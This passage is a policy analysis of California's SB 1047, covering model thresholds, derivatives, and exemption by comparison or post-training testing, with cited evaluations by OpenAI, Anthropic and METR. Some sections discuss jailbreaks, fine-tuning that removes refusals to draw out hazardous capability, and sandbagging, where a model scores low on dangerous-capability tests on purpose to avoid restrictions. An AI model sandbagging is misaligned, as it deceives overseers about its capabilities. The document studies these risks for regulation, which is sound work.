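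The second reading fits the purpose of the bill better, since the comparison is useful only if Acme's model is safe. But it would be hard on Zenith, whose 30 days for reporting a good-faith error would probably have run out long before a court ruled against Acme. Zenith's exemption could also be unreasonable if Acme had found the flaw in its own tests before Zenith's release, because Acme counts as another developer of a comparable model. This would be so even though Acme had no duty to warn Zenith.

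Zenith's model might still be harmless, because Acme's may have had a dangerous skill that a weaker model lacked. Zenith could try to show this by testing. But several of the duties it had skipped were due before training, so it could no longer meet them on time. The bill allowed developers who promptly reported an error to stop operating the model, catch up on their duties and run the tests. It would have been sensible to treat Zenith the same way, but the text did not guarantee this.

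Longer chains add another risk. A third company could compare its model with Zenith's, a fourth with the third's, and so on, all relying on Acme's tests. A long chain does no harm if every model really is no stronger than the one before, but errors can add up. If five developers in a row each underestimate their model and end up 0.1 units above their comparison model, the last one is 0.5 units above Acme's. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances about 0.55 units a year, so that model would be nearly a year ahead of the only one anybody had tested. Legislators could have prevented most of this by requiring each developer to compare its model with one that had passed tests, and to measure its own model after training.

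### When a cheap model is no longer plainly harmless

The comparison with an uncovered model has a different weakness, which is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that it falls about sixfold a year, though their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. At the central rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. The performance clause in the Senate text would have brought such a model within the bill. After 5 June, the bill would not have covered it, so it could have served as a comparison model as long as it manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities.

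That gets harder to say as cheap models improve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two open-weight models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks. Both did about as well as the best closed models from four or five months earlier. On longer simulated attacks GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind, and DeepSeek V4-Pro further back. A long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the closed models. (These are prices for using the models; what they cost to train is a separate matter.)

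Suppose a developer had trained a model of this quality for less than the bill's minimum cost, and Zenith wants to use it for comparison. The comparison fails, even though nobody has shown that the model could do $500 million of damage and AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. The model would have to *manifestly* lack hazardous capabilities, which is a demanding standard. A model does not meet it if a government institute has to test the model to find out how dangerous it is, even if the results are reassuring. Zenith would therefore have the full set of duties, although its model is no stronger than one whose developer has none.

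Zenith might reply that an uncovered model lacks a hazardous capability by definition, because the bill defined such a capability as something a *covered* model has. A court would be unlikely to accept this, because it would make the word "manifestly" redundant.

A better option is to train under the full duties and claim the exemption afterwards. The bill's baseline for judging harm included uncovered models, so if anyone can download a cheap uncovered model that gives the same help as Zenith's, the capability of Zenith's model arguably doesn't count against the exemption. On this argument, the more dangerous the cheap model is, the more Zenith's model could do and still qualify.

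## Claiming the exemption after training, by testing

The testing route was for developers with no suitable comparison model, such as a company whose new model would be stronger than anything already exempt. The developer trained its model under all the duties, tested it, and could drop most of those duties if the results were good enough. The complaint that developers had to test a model before training it does not apply to this route.

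### From the safety protocol to the certificate

The developer had to choose its tests and pass marks before training began. Under the California Legislature's 5 June text, the safety protocol that named them also had to explain in detail how the testing would:

- include fine-tuning and other changes by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities;
- allow for modifications that other people might make later;
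- leave a reasonable margin for safety;
- deal with the chance that someone could use the model to modify models, or to create another covered model, in ways that produced hazardous capabilities.

Outsiders had to be able to repeat the tests from the description.

A developer that has written down its pass mark in advance will find it harder to call a worrying score acceptable. But the bill let developers revise their protocols and did not forbid them from doing so after seeing the test results. They had to follow their own procedure for revisions and send the new version to the Frontier Model Division within 10 business days.

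Once training ended, the developer ran the tests and certified the results. A developer whose model failed could still release it with safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* that this was little help to developers of open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. An exemption mainly saved money and effort for a company that kept its model on its own servers, but it could determine whether an open-weight developer released its model at all.

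### How sure the developer had to be

The original standard was to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Taken literally, that meant ruling out even a possibility that the model might come close to having one. The 5 June text replaced this standard with "reasonable assurance".

Elsewhere, the bill already required a safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a hazardous model, or that its safeguards would be good enough if it did. Under the Senate text, a developer therefore seems to have needed more certainty to call its model harmless than to promise to control a dangerous one. The June amendment aligned the two standards.

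Neither version gave a percentage, and some people doubted that anyone could meet the standard. Jessica Taylor, whom Mowshowitz quoted, saw no way for a developer to give such assurance about its protocol in good faith, because nobody knew how to prevent jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Mowshowitz agreed about jailbreaks. He proposed assuming that users would jailbreak every closed model and strip the safeguards from every open one, and giving expert testers the same kind of access.

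Events since then suggest that the bill was right to ignore safeguards at this stage. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers it uses against chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed earlier. (A classifier here is a program that screens what goes into and comes out of a model.)

The safety margin came on top of all this. In simplified form, the developer had to show that

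measured ability + gain from modification + safety margin < hazardous level

For example, a developer might decide that a score of 60 percent on a virology test marks the hazardous level. Its model scores 38 percent, or 46 after outside experts modify it. The developer adds 8 points for measurement error and for methods that don't exist yet, which makes 54. That is below 60, but the bill also required that the model not *come close* to the hazardous level, even after the margin. The developer would therefore need both a margin on the score and a gap between the adjusted score and 60, and the bill didn't specify the size of either.

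The example also makes the science look more settled than it is. Nobody knows what score on a virology test corresponds to mass casualties, so a developer would have had to justify the 60 percent threshold as well as its 54 percent figure.

### How much modification to allow for

The Senate text set no limit on how much further training could count as a post-training modification. Mowshowitz gave the example of a company that takes Meta's Llama 3 400B and trains it with another 10^27 FLOP. That is nearly 28 times the compute estimated earlier for a 400-billion-parameter model, and very little of the result would come from Meta's work. Taken literally, the Senate text still required Meta to account for this further training. One critic argued that a developer could not have published even an untrained model.

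The 5 June text limited derivative models to 25 percent of the original compute. The natural reading is that this limit also applied to the modifications a developer had to consider, since anything larger produces somebody else's model, though this was not explicit in the text.

Even 25 percent is a lot to test. If the original training cost $100 million, someone could spend $25 million modifying the model. A developer that tried one modification of that size for each of the bill's four harms would spend another $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised a similar concern about a limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which made the original developer responsible for fine-tuning with nearly a third of the compute used to train a model at the threshold. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. A developer would have had to try smaller modifications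 and extrapolate.

The bill also set no time limit, so a developer had to consider what people might do to its model with methods invented years later, which nobody can test. One supporter of the bill proposed counting only methods that would exist within two years, and thought counting only current methods would also be reasonable.

Nick Moran, another critic whom Mowshowitz quoted, compared the rule to banning the sale of blank books because a buyer might write something dangerous in one. In his example, a developer teaches its model no chemistry, and someone then fine-tunes it on chemical weapons manuals. Mowshowitz thought the developer should be responsible if the fine-tuning was cheap and the resulting model helped substantially more than the manuals alone. If the fine-tuning cost about as much as the original training, he accepted the comparison with a blank book.

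His distinction has an awkward consequence for cheap models. At Clark's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million. Spending another $2 million on training would double the investment in that model, but would add only 2 percent to the investment in a $100 million model. A limit set as a share of the original compute therefore protects the developer of a cheap model well. But no version of the bill gave this protection to the cheap models that needed it most. The Senate text covered them through the performance clause but set no limit on modifications. The 5 June text added the limit, but it also removed the performance clause.

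### A baseline that rises with each exemption

From 5 June, a dangerous ability counted as hazardous only if it went significantly beyond what people could already do with search engines, smaller models and exempt models. A model evaluator objected that this would keep raising the threshold. Evaluators usually measure uplift, the extra help a model gives compared with resources such as web search. If they also had to subtract the help available from every model not yet classified as dangerous, a new model would count as hazardous only if it was more dangerous than all of those models. The evaluator was already fairly confident that some open-weight models gave bad actors at least a little uplift, and asked how much would count.

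In a hypothetical example, novices with a search engine complete 10 percent of a simulated weapons task, and a regulator treats 10 extra points as significant. One developer's model raises the figure to 18 percent and gets an exemption. The next model raises it to 26 percent, and a third to 34. Each model adds only 8 points to the one before, but novices using the third complete more than three times as much of the task as they did with the search engine.

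The reply is that the old baseline was worse. Besides the payroll problem described earlier, it handled combinations of models poorly. Charles Foster, also quoted by Mowshowitz, described a case in which developer A releases a safe model, developer B releases an unsafe one, and a third party cheaply combines the two. A might have been at fault under the old wording, but under the new wording it can answer that the third party could have used any exempt model instead of A's.

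Both arguments are sound, and legislators could have addressed both by including exempt models but fixing the baseline at a particular date. They could also have distinguished between open and closed models, but the bill put both kinds in the baseline. Once people have downloaded an exempt open-weight model, nobody can take it back, so a second model with the same abilities adds little danger. The developer of a closed model, however, can withdraw it or cut off a suspicious user.

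When the committee rewrote this part of the bill, it excluded harms from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible", which was close to what the bill's author and sponsors said they had meant. The committee admitted that this solution did not account for online information that had come from another advanced AI model, so the baseline could still have risen.

OpenAI researchers later described the same danger without reference to any law. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach dangerous levels without a clear jump in any one release. They recommended assessing absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

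### OpenAI's attempt to bring out the worst in its own model

Their study also comes closest to a public trial of the testing route. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers did much of what SB 1047 would have required, although the bill probably would not have covered a model that small. They tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

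Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not have trained such a model from scratch. They produced a version that almost never refused dangerous requests, and gave the model further training in each field. They then compared the results with those of o3, OpenAI's closed model, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" capability level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

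| Test | The modified gpt-oss model's result | How other models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of a biological attack | Above the expert baseline of about 20 percent | Three open-weight models were within the margin of error; o3 was better |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point above o3 | Kimi K2 was about equal |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the expert baseline of 54 percent | DeepSeek R1-0528 was slightly worse; o3 was better |
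| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Clearly above the other open-weight models | o3 was better |
| SecureBio's four biology tests, on average | About equal to o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing was 3 to 5 points worse |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Slightly above the original gpt-oss, within the margin of error | o3 was better |
| Five simulated networks, without hints | 0 percent | o3 also scored 0 percent |

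The written questions on biological attacks show why a developer has to test modified versions. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one scored higher than the experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have mistaken its refusals for a lack of knowledge.

The extra training improved hacking performance very little. The original model had never refused those tests, so there was no hidden ability to uncover. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach a 75 percent success rate on the professional challenges. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but it would deter someone attacking a live system, where somebody might notice.

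OpenAI had also cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half. The researchers saw no visible difference from this when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. So a developer can't assume that removing some dangerous material will get its model through the tests.

The hacking results would probably have supported an exemption. The model failed on every simulated network, even after specialists had trained it for hacking, and those networks were simpler than real company systems. The biology results are less clear. The modified model did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and o3 was below High. But OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so o3 may not have been far below that level. Even so, a model could reach High without having what the bill called a hazardous capability, because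 High requires giving a novice meaningful help, which is a lower bar than enabling mass casualties.

The researchers probably overestimated what gpt-oss added, because they did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training. But a determined attacker might have got further than they did, because they used fairly small sets of training data and basic tools, and did not try restoring the biology material that OpenAI had cut. Some margins of error were several points wide, about as large as the model's lead over DeepSeek on SecureBio's tests. A budget in the millions is also between 1 and 10 percent of the cost of a $100 million model, well short of the 25 percent that the bill would have allowed a modifier to spend.

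### Cases where developers could not rule out danger

Three months before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Anthropic decided that it could not yet rule out danger from one of its own models. Anthropic's safety policy calls for stricter safeguards when a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability, or when the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below that level. This resembles the exemption, because strict duties apply until the developer can show that the model is far enough below the dangerous level.

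In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards, though it had not determined whether the model needed them, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*. It had been able to rule out that need for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The concern was that the model might help people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that someone could try to make something like Covid or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", as quoted in the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

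The safeguards included classifiers to block dangerous answers and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold, much as the testing route could have let a developer drop its duties. The company also wanted practice in running the safeguards before it needed them. Its decision to use them is therefore evidence that it wasn't sure whether the model was below the threshold, and weaker evidence that testing could not have settled this.

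By 2026, Anthropic was having similar trouble with a different ability, automating research and development. SB 1047 did not list this ability as a harm, but it required a developer's protocol to consider whether people could use its model to create a more dangerous one. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page recorded that the company had determined Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, with a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out.

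In its risk report of the same month, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument and some non-public material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. According to that report, the company's best task-based tests were by then saturated, so they could no longer show that a model lacked an ability.

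In October 2026, METR reviewed another part of the August report, on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz noted that METR questioned the method but affirmed the low risk.

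SB 1047 would have granted an exemption on the ground of limited capability. But METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A best guess of this kind falls short of reasonable assurance, so an executive could honestly believe that the model was safe but lack the test results needed to certify it.

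Tests of Claude Mythos had the opposite result. In April 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that general access would have given attackers previously unknown ways into every major operating system and browser. Anthropic at first restricted the model to selected partners that could use it for defence. A developer could not have claimed an exemption for such a model, but could still have released it with safeguards. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He also cited "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for the company's strict safeguards in biology.

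The developer of an open-weight model could not have followed Anthropic's example. In the AISI tests described earlier, two open-weight models were only months behind the best closed models at hacking. If the gap stays that small, an open-weight model may become too dangerous for an exemption only months after a closed model does. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

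### Tests that understate a model's abilities

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the test failed to bring it out. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, summarises advice on designing safety tests that Anthropic published in November 2026. Anthropic said that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it" (an eval is a test of a model). Existing tests can be hard to reproduce, and results can change when the answers are reordered or when multiple-choice questions are made open. SB 1047 required a protocol detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Repeating them would have exposed some of these problems but would not have shown which format gave the right result.

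Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time rare harmful actions well. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reported that Anthropic had not drawn out the model's full ability, which undermined its confidence in the result, and that it had no alternative test. Mowshowitz recommended assuming that future models would have this timing ability.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a high score on a dangerous-capability test leads to restrictions, a model that recognises the test and has aims of its own has a reason to do badly. Anthropic looked for signs of sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its own tests, including some from unfinished versions of Opus 4.6. It thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz doubted that developers could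 keep relying on that assumption, and expected it to fail when the stakes were highest.

Under SB 1047, a developer that relied on a sandbagged test could have lost its exemption, because by 2026 it would have struggled to argue that sandbagging was unforeseeable. Further training like OpenAI's on gpt-oss might have helped, since rewarding high scores should make it harder for a model to keep scoring low. It would have been less useful for most of the bill's harms, because developers can safely train and test for those only on harmless substitutes for the real task.

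## When a cheap base model brings a developer under the California bill

The three versions of SB 1047 defined covered models and derivative models differently, so the bill's treatment of a company that started from a cheap base model changed twice during 2024. The Senate text could cover a cheap model if its developer had trained it from scratch. From 5 June the bill no longer covered cheap models, and a company building on one would have come under it only by adding nearly $100 million of its own training.

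### The Senate text: strict on cheap models, silent on further training

The Senate text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its performance clause also covered models trained with less compute if the amount was "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected" to match the performance of a model trained with that much compute in 2024 on the usual benchmarks.

The clause depended on what a developer could expect, so a model that performed worse than planned would still have been covered. The wording is less clear about whether it covered a model that performed unexpectedly well.

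It was also unclear which 2024 model set the standard. Some critics thought one badly trained model above 10^26 FLOP might lower the standard for every developer. Mowshowitz read the standard as what a state-of-the-art training run of that size would have produced in 2024, so a poor model trained with 10^26 FLOP would not have lowered it. Greenblatt agreed with that reading but wanted the bill to state it. Even under that reading, developers might have had to estimate the scores of a model nobody had trained, and the Frontier Model Division's guidance was not due until July 2026.

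The clause was unpopular. Neil Chilson, another critic, called it anticompetitive because a company that found a cheaper way to match the large developers would still have faced their compliance costs. MultiState reported a related concern that the bill would cover more and more small models over time. Mowshowitz accepted that this could happen. He wrote that by 2027 many companies might have small models as good as the next generation of large ones, and perhaps none could honestly claim an exemption. He thought the bill should cover them in that case, because a model's training compute does not change what it can do.

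Greenblatt supported the bill but would have dropped the clause. He distrusted benchmarks, which developers can train for, and thought a single number would cause less alarm. He also expected training methods to improve much faster than computing got cheaper, so he thought a fixed compute threshold would keep the bill confined to expensive models for longer. He acknowledged the drawback that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be hazardous.

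The Senate text was far more lenient toward companies that started from someone else's model. It defined a derivative model as any derivative of another AI model, including a modified copy or a combination with other software, and excepted only an "entirely independently trained" model. A derivative therefore kept that status no matter how much further training it received.

In Mowshowitz's example, a company called Acme trains Llama 3 400B with another 10^27 FLOP to make Acme-5. Acme would have had no duties because Acme-5 is a modified copy of Meta's model. Meta would have had duties only if Llama 3 400B was itself covered under the performance clause, which Mowshowitz thought possible but not certain. Otherwise, nobody would have had any duties for a model trained with ten times the threshold.

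A company that spent $5 million training an efficient model from scratch could therefore have owed the full set of duties, while a company that downloaded a model and spent $1 billion on it owed none. Greenblatt and Mowshowitz both expected courts to avoid this result but wanted the text fixed. The words "modified copy" would have made the result hard for a judge to avoid.

Developers had other possible ways to avoid the bill's duties. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, notes that a derivative did not have to belong to a different company. A developer could train a model, copy it unchanged onto other machines and argue that the copy was a derivative. The definition of "developer" also excluded any "application developer using sourced models", and Acme might have claimed to be one.

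### The 25 percent line

Mowshowitz proposed that a model should stop counting as a derivative once further training used more than some share of the original compute (he suggested 10, 25 or 50 percent) or more than 10^26 FLOP. Greenblatt proposed a threshold of 25 percent of either the original compute or the original cost. He included cost because a company might spend little on compute and a lot on high-quality data, though he wasn't sure anyone could enforce such a rule.

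One of the critics who raised the problem thought patches like these would always leave some cases unresolved. He preferred a general duty on developers not to make hazardous capabilities significantly easier to acquire. That duty might have been a better test of Meta's responsibility, but Acme could not have used it to determine whether it had become a developer.

The 5 June text adopted the 25 percent share of compute and neither of the additions. Acme-5 would no longer have been a derivative. But leaving out the additions had consequences at both ends of the scale:

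- **Very large base models.** With a base trained on 10^27 FLOP, Acme could add 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the threshold for a covered model, and still have a derivative. Mowshowitz's version would have made it a new model.
- **Cheap base models.** With a base that cost $4 million to train, Acme could spend $500,000 on computing and $3 million on data written by experts. Its compute is only 12.5 percent of the original, so the model remains a derivative. Greenblatt's version would have counted the data.

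The new line applied to a model that someone had "fine-tuned". Mowshowitz wanted the text to explicitly include the kind of large-scale training developers use to build a model in the first place, which the bill's definition of fine-tuning probably did cover. The definition fits less well when a company trains a new model on an existing model's answers. The company copies no weights and fine-tunes nothing, but it could argue that its model was a derivative because it was not "entirely independently trained".

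The text also did not specify how to count several rounds of training by different companies. Suppose five companies in a row each add 20 percent to the compute of the model they received. The last model then has about 2.5 times the compute of the first. If "the original model" means the one each company started from, no company has crossed the threshold. If it means the first model in the chain, the answer depends on whether a company's share includes earlier companies' training.

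The 5 June text required some developers to give modifiers enough information to tell whether they had crossed the threshold of 25 percent of the original model's training compute. In practice, that meant disclosing the original compute figure. The duty applied before release if the developer provided the model in a form that people could fine-tune.

Developers had to disclose a model's compute unless the model was exempt or was too small or cheap to be covered. Someone who downloaded a cheap open-weight model would have had to estimate its compute at six operations per active parameter per token, which works if the developer has published the number of active parameters and tokens.

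The missing figure would have made no difference to most users of cheap models, because their own products were far smaller than a covered model. It would have mattered more to someone spending tens of millions of dollars to further train a large base model whose developer had disclosed nothing.

### Fine-tuning in the final text

The final text kept the 5 June thresholds of more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million for new models. It replaced the 25 percent line with a second kind of covered model, made by fine-tuning another covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. Below that level, the fine-tuned model was generally a "covered model derivative", and the original developer remained responsible for it.

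The final text replaced the 25 percent threshold with a fixed one of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The two rules give the same threshold for a base model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. For a base model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the older rule would have let a modifier use up to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP before becoming a developer, and the final text would have allowed only 12 percent of that.

The privacy committee introduced the 3 × 10^25 figure in June without a minimum cost, and Wiener added the $10 million minimum in August. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, presented the minimum in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as permanent protection for people who work on open models. Anyone who used less than $10 million of compute to fine-tune a covered model would have had no obligations, and no agency could have lowered that amount.

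Calvin also explained that only a person's own fine-tuning counted. Someone who downloaded an open model would not have had to find out how much fine-tuning others had already done. He expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from coordinating to split a large training run into smaller ones.

These rules applied only if the base was itself a covered model. The committee's summary of its June amendments left out that condition and described the second category as an existing model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that read only the summary could have believed that fine-tuning a smaller base with that much compute would make it a developer.

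### Four cases

The differences are easier to see with numbers. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at roughly $100 million in mid-2024, which is $1 for every 10^18 FLOP. At that price:

cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ 10^18

In cases (a) to (c), Acme trains a base model that another company made. In case (d), it trains a new model from scratch. The table gives Acme's position in each case.

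| Case | Senate text | 5 June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Base of 4 × 10^24 FLOP ($4 million); Acme adds 2 × 10^24 ($2 million), or 50 percent | No duties: derivative | No duties: a new model, but too small | No duties: base not covered, and the new model is too small |
| (b) Base of 1.2 × 10^26 ($120 million); Acme adds 2 × 10^25 ($20 million), or 17 percent | No duties: derivative | No duties: derivative | No duties: covered model derivative |
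| (b) Same base; Acme adds 4 × 10^25 ($40 million), or 33 percent | No duties: derivative | Full duties or an exemption if the base's compute counts; otherwise none | Full duties |
| (c) Base of 8 × 10^25 ($80 million); Acme adds 8 × 10^25 ($80 million), or 100 percent | No duties: derivative | Full duties or an exemption if the base's compute counts; otherwise none | Full duties if the base's compute counts; otherwise none |
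| (d) New model of 5 × 10^24 ($5 million) that meets the performance standard for 2024 | Full duties or an exemption | No duties | No duties |

"No duties" means that Acme would have had no duties as a developer of a covered model. It might still have had to accept some conditions in the base model's licence. In both versions of case (b), the base is a covered model, so unless it was exempt, its developer would have had to set "reasonable requirements" for companies that made derivatives.

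Case (d) is the one in which a cheap model makes an exemption necessary, and it was likely to become common. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer could match the 2024 standard with 5 × 10^24 FLOP after about 20 months. At a threefold rate, that would take nearly three years.

The Senate text could also have covered the base model in case (a), if its developer could have expected it to perform that well. That developer would then have needed an exemption, but Acme would not have, even though it had a better version of the same model.

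### Whose compute counts

Three entries in the table depend on the meaning of "trained using". In the second version of case (b), the finished model has had 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP of training in total, but Acme supplied only 4 × 10^25 of it. In case (c), the total is also 1.6 × 10^26, but neither company reached the threshold alone.

There are good arguments for counting both the base model's compute and Acme's under the 5 June text. The definition did not mention who had trained the model. The $100 million was what the compute would cost at average cloud prices, so it made no difference that Acme got the base for free. Counting the total also gives the 25 percent line a sensible purpose, which Mowshowitz understood as moving responsibility from the original developer to the modifier. If only Acme's own compute counted, no one would be responsible for the model in case (b), because it would no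 longer be a derivative of the base and would be too small to be covered in its own right.

On the other hand, developers had to assess the cost "at the time of training", which is easier to apply to their own training. Many would also have had no right to know how much compute had gone into the base model. The first reading still seems stronger, but a company in Acme's position would have wanted a legal opinion before spending $40 million.

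Under the final text, Acme would have been a developer in case (b), because the base was a covered model and Acme's fine-tuning passed both limits. The text left case (c) open, but there is more reason to think Acme would not have been a developer. It defined a developer as a person who performs the initial training of a covered model with enough compute and cost, and in case (c) nobody did that alone. Calvin's explanation that people were responsible only for their own fine-tuning supports the same reading, although he was discussing models built on covered ones. Under the committee's summary, by contrast, Acme would have been a developer in case (c), since 8 × 10^25 is well over 3 × 10^25.

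Even the broader reading would have caught few companies under the 5 June text. To come under the bill by modifying a base that was not covered, Acme had to meet two conditions:

Acme's compute > 25 percent of the base's compute

Acme's compute + the base's compute > 10^26 FLOP

The smallest amount that satisfies both is just over 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $20 million, and it is enough only with a base of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. With a smaller base, Acme would have to add more. For the $4 million base from case (a), it would have to add more than 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or $96 million. On the narrower reading, Acme would have to spend more than $100 million whatever base it used.

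A developer using a cheap base model could therefore cross the 25 percent line by spending very little, but crossing it had almost no effect. In case (a), Acme could cross it with a little over $1 million of training, and its model would legally be new but remain outside the bill. Only a company already spending on the scale of a large developer had to think about exemptions.

### The dispute over the $100 million floor

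Wiener replaced the performance clause with the $100 million minimum cost to answer critics who feared that the bill would extend to small companies. The legal blog Inside Global Tech likewise described the minimum as a way to exclude small companies' models. Mowshowitz thought the change severely weakened the bill, because developers could use more compute without being covered as computing got cheaper.

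He expected the price of 10^26 FLOP to fall below $100 million within the year, which would make the compute threshold redundant. The price may already have fallen that far. At Jack Clark's lower estimate of $70 million, the base model in case (b) costs $84 million and is not covered, but at his estimate of $110 million for older chips, it costs $132 million and is covered. The bill called for "average market prices of cloud compute as reasonably assessed by the developer", so whether a model costing close to $100 million was covered could have depended on which chips its developer included in the average.

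The effect grows with time. The table shows the training compute at which each version of the bill would begin to cover a well-designed new model if the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year and methods improve at the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimate. The 30 percent figure is only illustrative.

| | 2024 | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate text, with the performance clause | 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
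| 5 June and final texts, with the $100 million floor | 10^26 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |

After two years, the second figure is more than 70 times the first. Most of that comes from better methods, while cheaper computing accounts for a factor of two. If methods did not improve at all, which is the low end of Ho and colleagues' range, the gap would be only a factor of two. Inflation would have widened the gap a little, because the $100 million rose with consumer prices from 2026.

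Mowshowitz thought the damage might still be small. He expected the most capable models to soon cost far more than $100 million, so the bill would cover them. Anyone training a model for around $100 million would usually be behind those leaders and could have claimed an exemption by comparison, so the change would mostly save them paperwork. He also thought it helped to make it obvious that universities and small businesses had nothing to fear.

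Greenblatt was less worried. He argued that if developers can fairly reliably gain capability by spending more, the first hazardous model will probably be very expensive, and the bill would cover it. By the time $100 million could buy the same capability, AI might already have transformed the world, or the government would at least have had time to respond. He made exceptions for cases where hazardous models arrive very soon or an advance in methods suddenly makes them cheap, but he considered both unlikely and thought many other safety plans would fare badly in those cases too. Another commenter called the bill "mildly weakened", since it still covered the largest companies, but expected the approach to fail in the long run.

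Greenblatt's argument is more reassuring if the delay is long. If the first hazardous model costs $1 billion and methods improve sixfold a year, the same capability will cost $100 million after about 15 months, or sooner if computing also gets cheaper. Legislators can act in that time, but SB 1047 took nearly eight months to reach a veto. They would have longer if the first such model costs $10 billion or if methods improve more slowly.

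Under the final text, a state agency could have revised the compute thresholds from 2027 but not the dollar amounts, so only the legislature could have extended the bill to cheaper models. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Guide to SB 1047* that changing the compute threshold could take a model out of the bill but could not bring one in. A dangerous model built for $90 million would have stayed outside the bill even if the agency had cut the threshold to 10^24 FLOP. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had recognised this in June and accepted that new legislation might be needed if models trained with 10^26 FLOP became both cheap and dangerous.

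### A copy that fits neither definition

The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning created a separate problem. Under the final text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a covered model derivative if it was fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which … exceeds ten million dollars". A copy fine-tuned for $10,000 was therefore not a derivative under that clause, and it was not a new covered model either.

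This looks like a drafting mistake. The June amendments had treated every copy fine-tuned below the compute limit as a derivative, and the August amendments added the same words about cost to both definitions. In the first definition, those words protected small modifiers, as Wiener intended, but in the second they meant the original developer no longer had to guard against the cheapest modifications. These include removing a model's safeguards, which usually takes very little training. Inside Global Tech summarised the bill as though all fine-tuned copies were derivatives, which is presumably what legislators meant.

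A court could have reached the sensible result in other ways. A cheaply fine-tuned copy might count as a derivative once someone combined it with other software. The original developer also had to test for the risks of post-training modifications, which included fine-tuning regardless of cost. If someone used the copy to cause a disaster, the covered model it came from might have "materially enabled" the harm.

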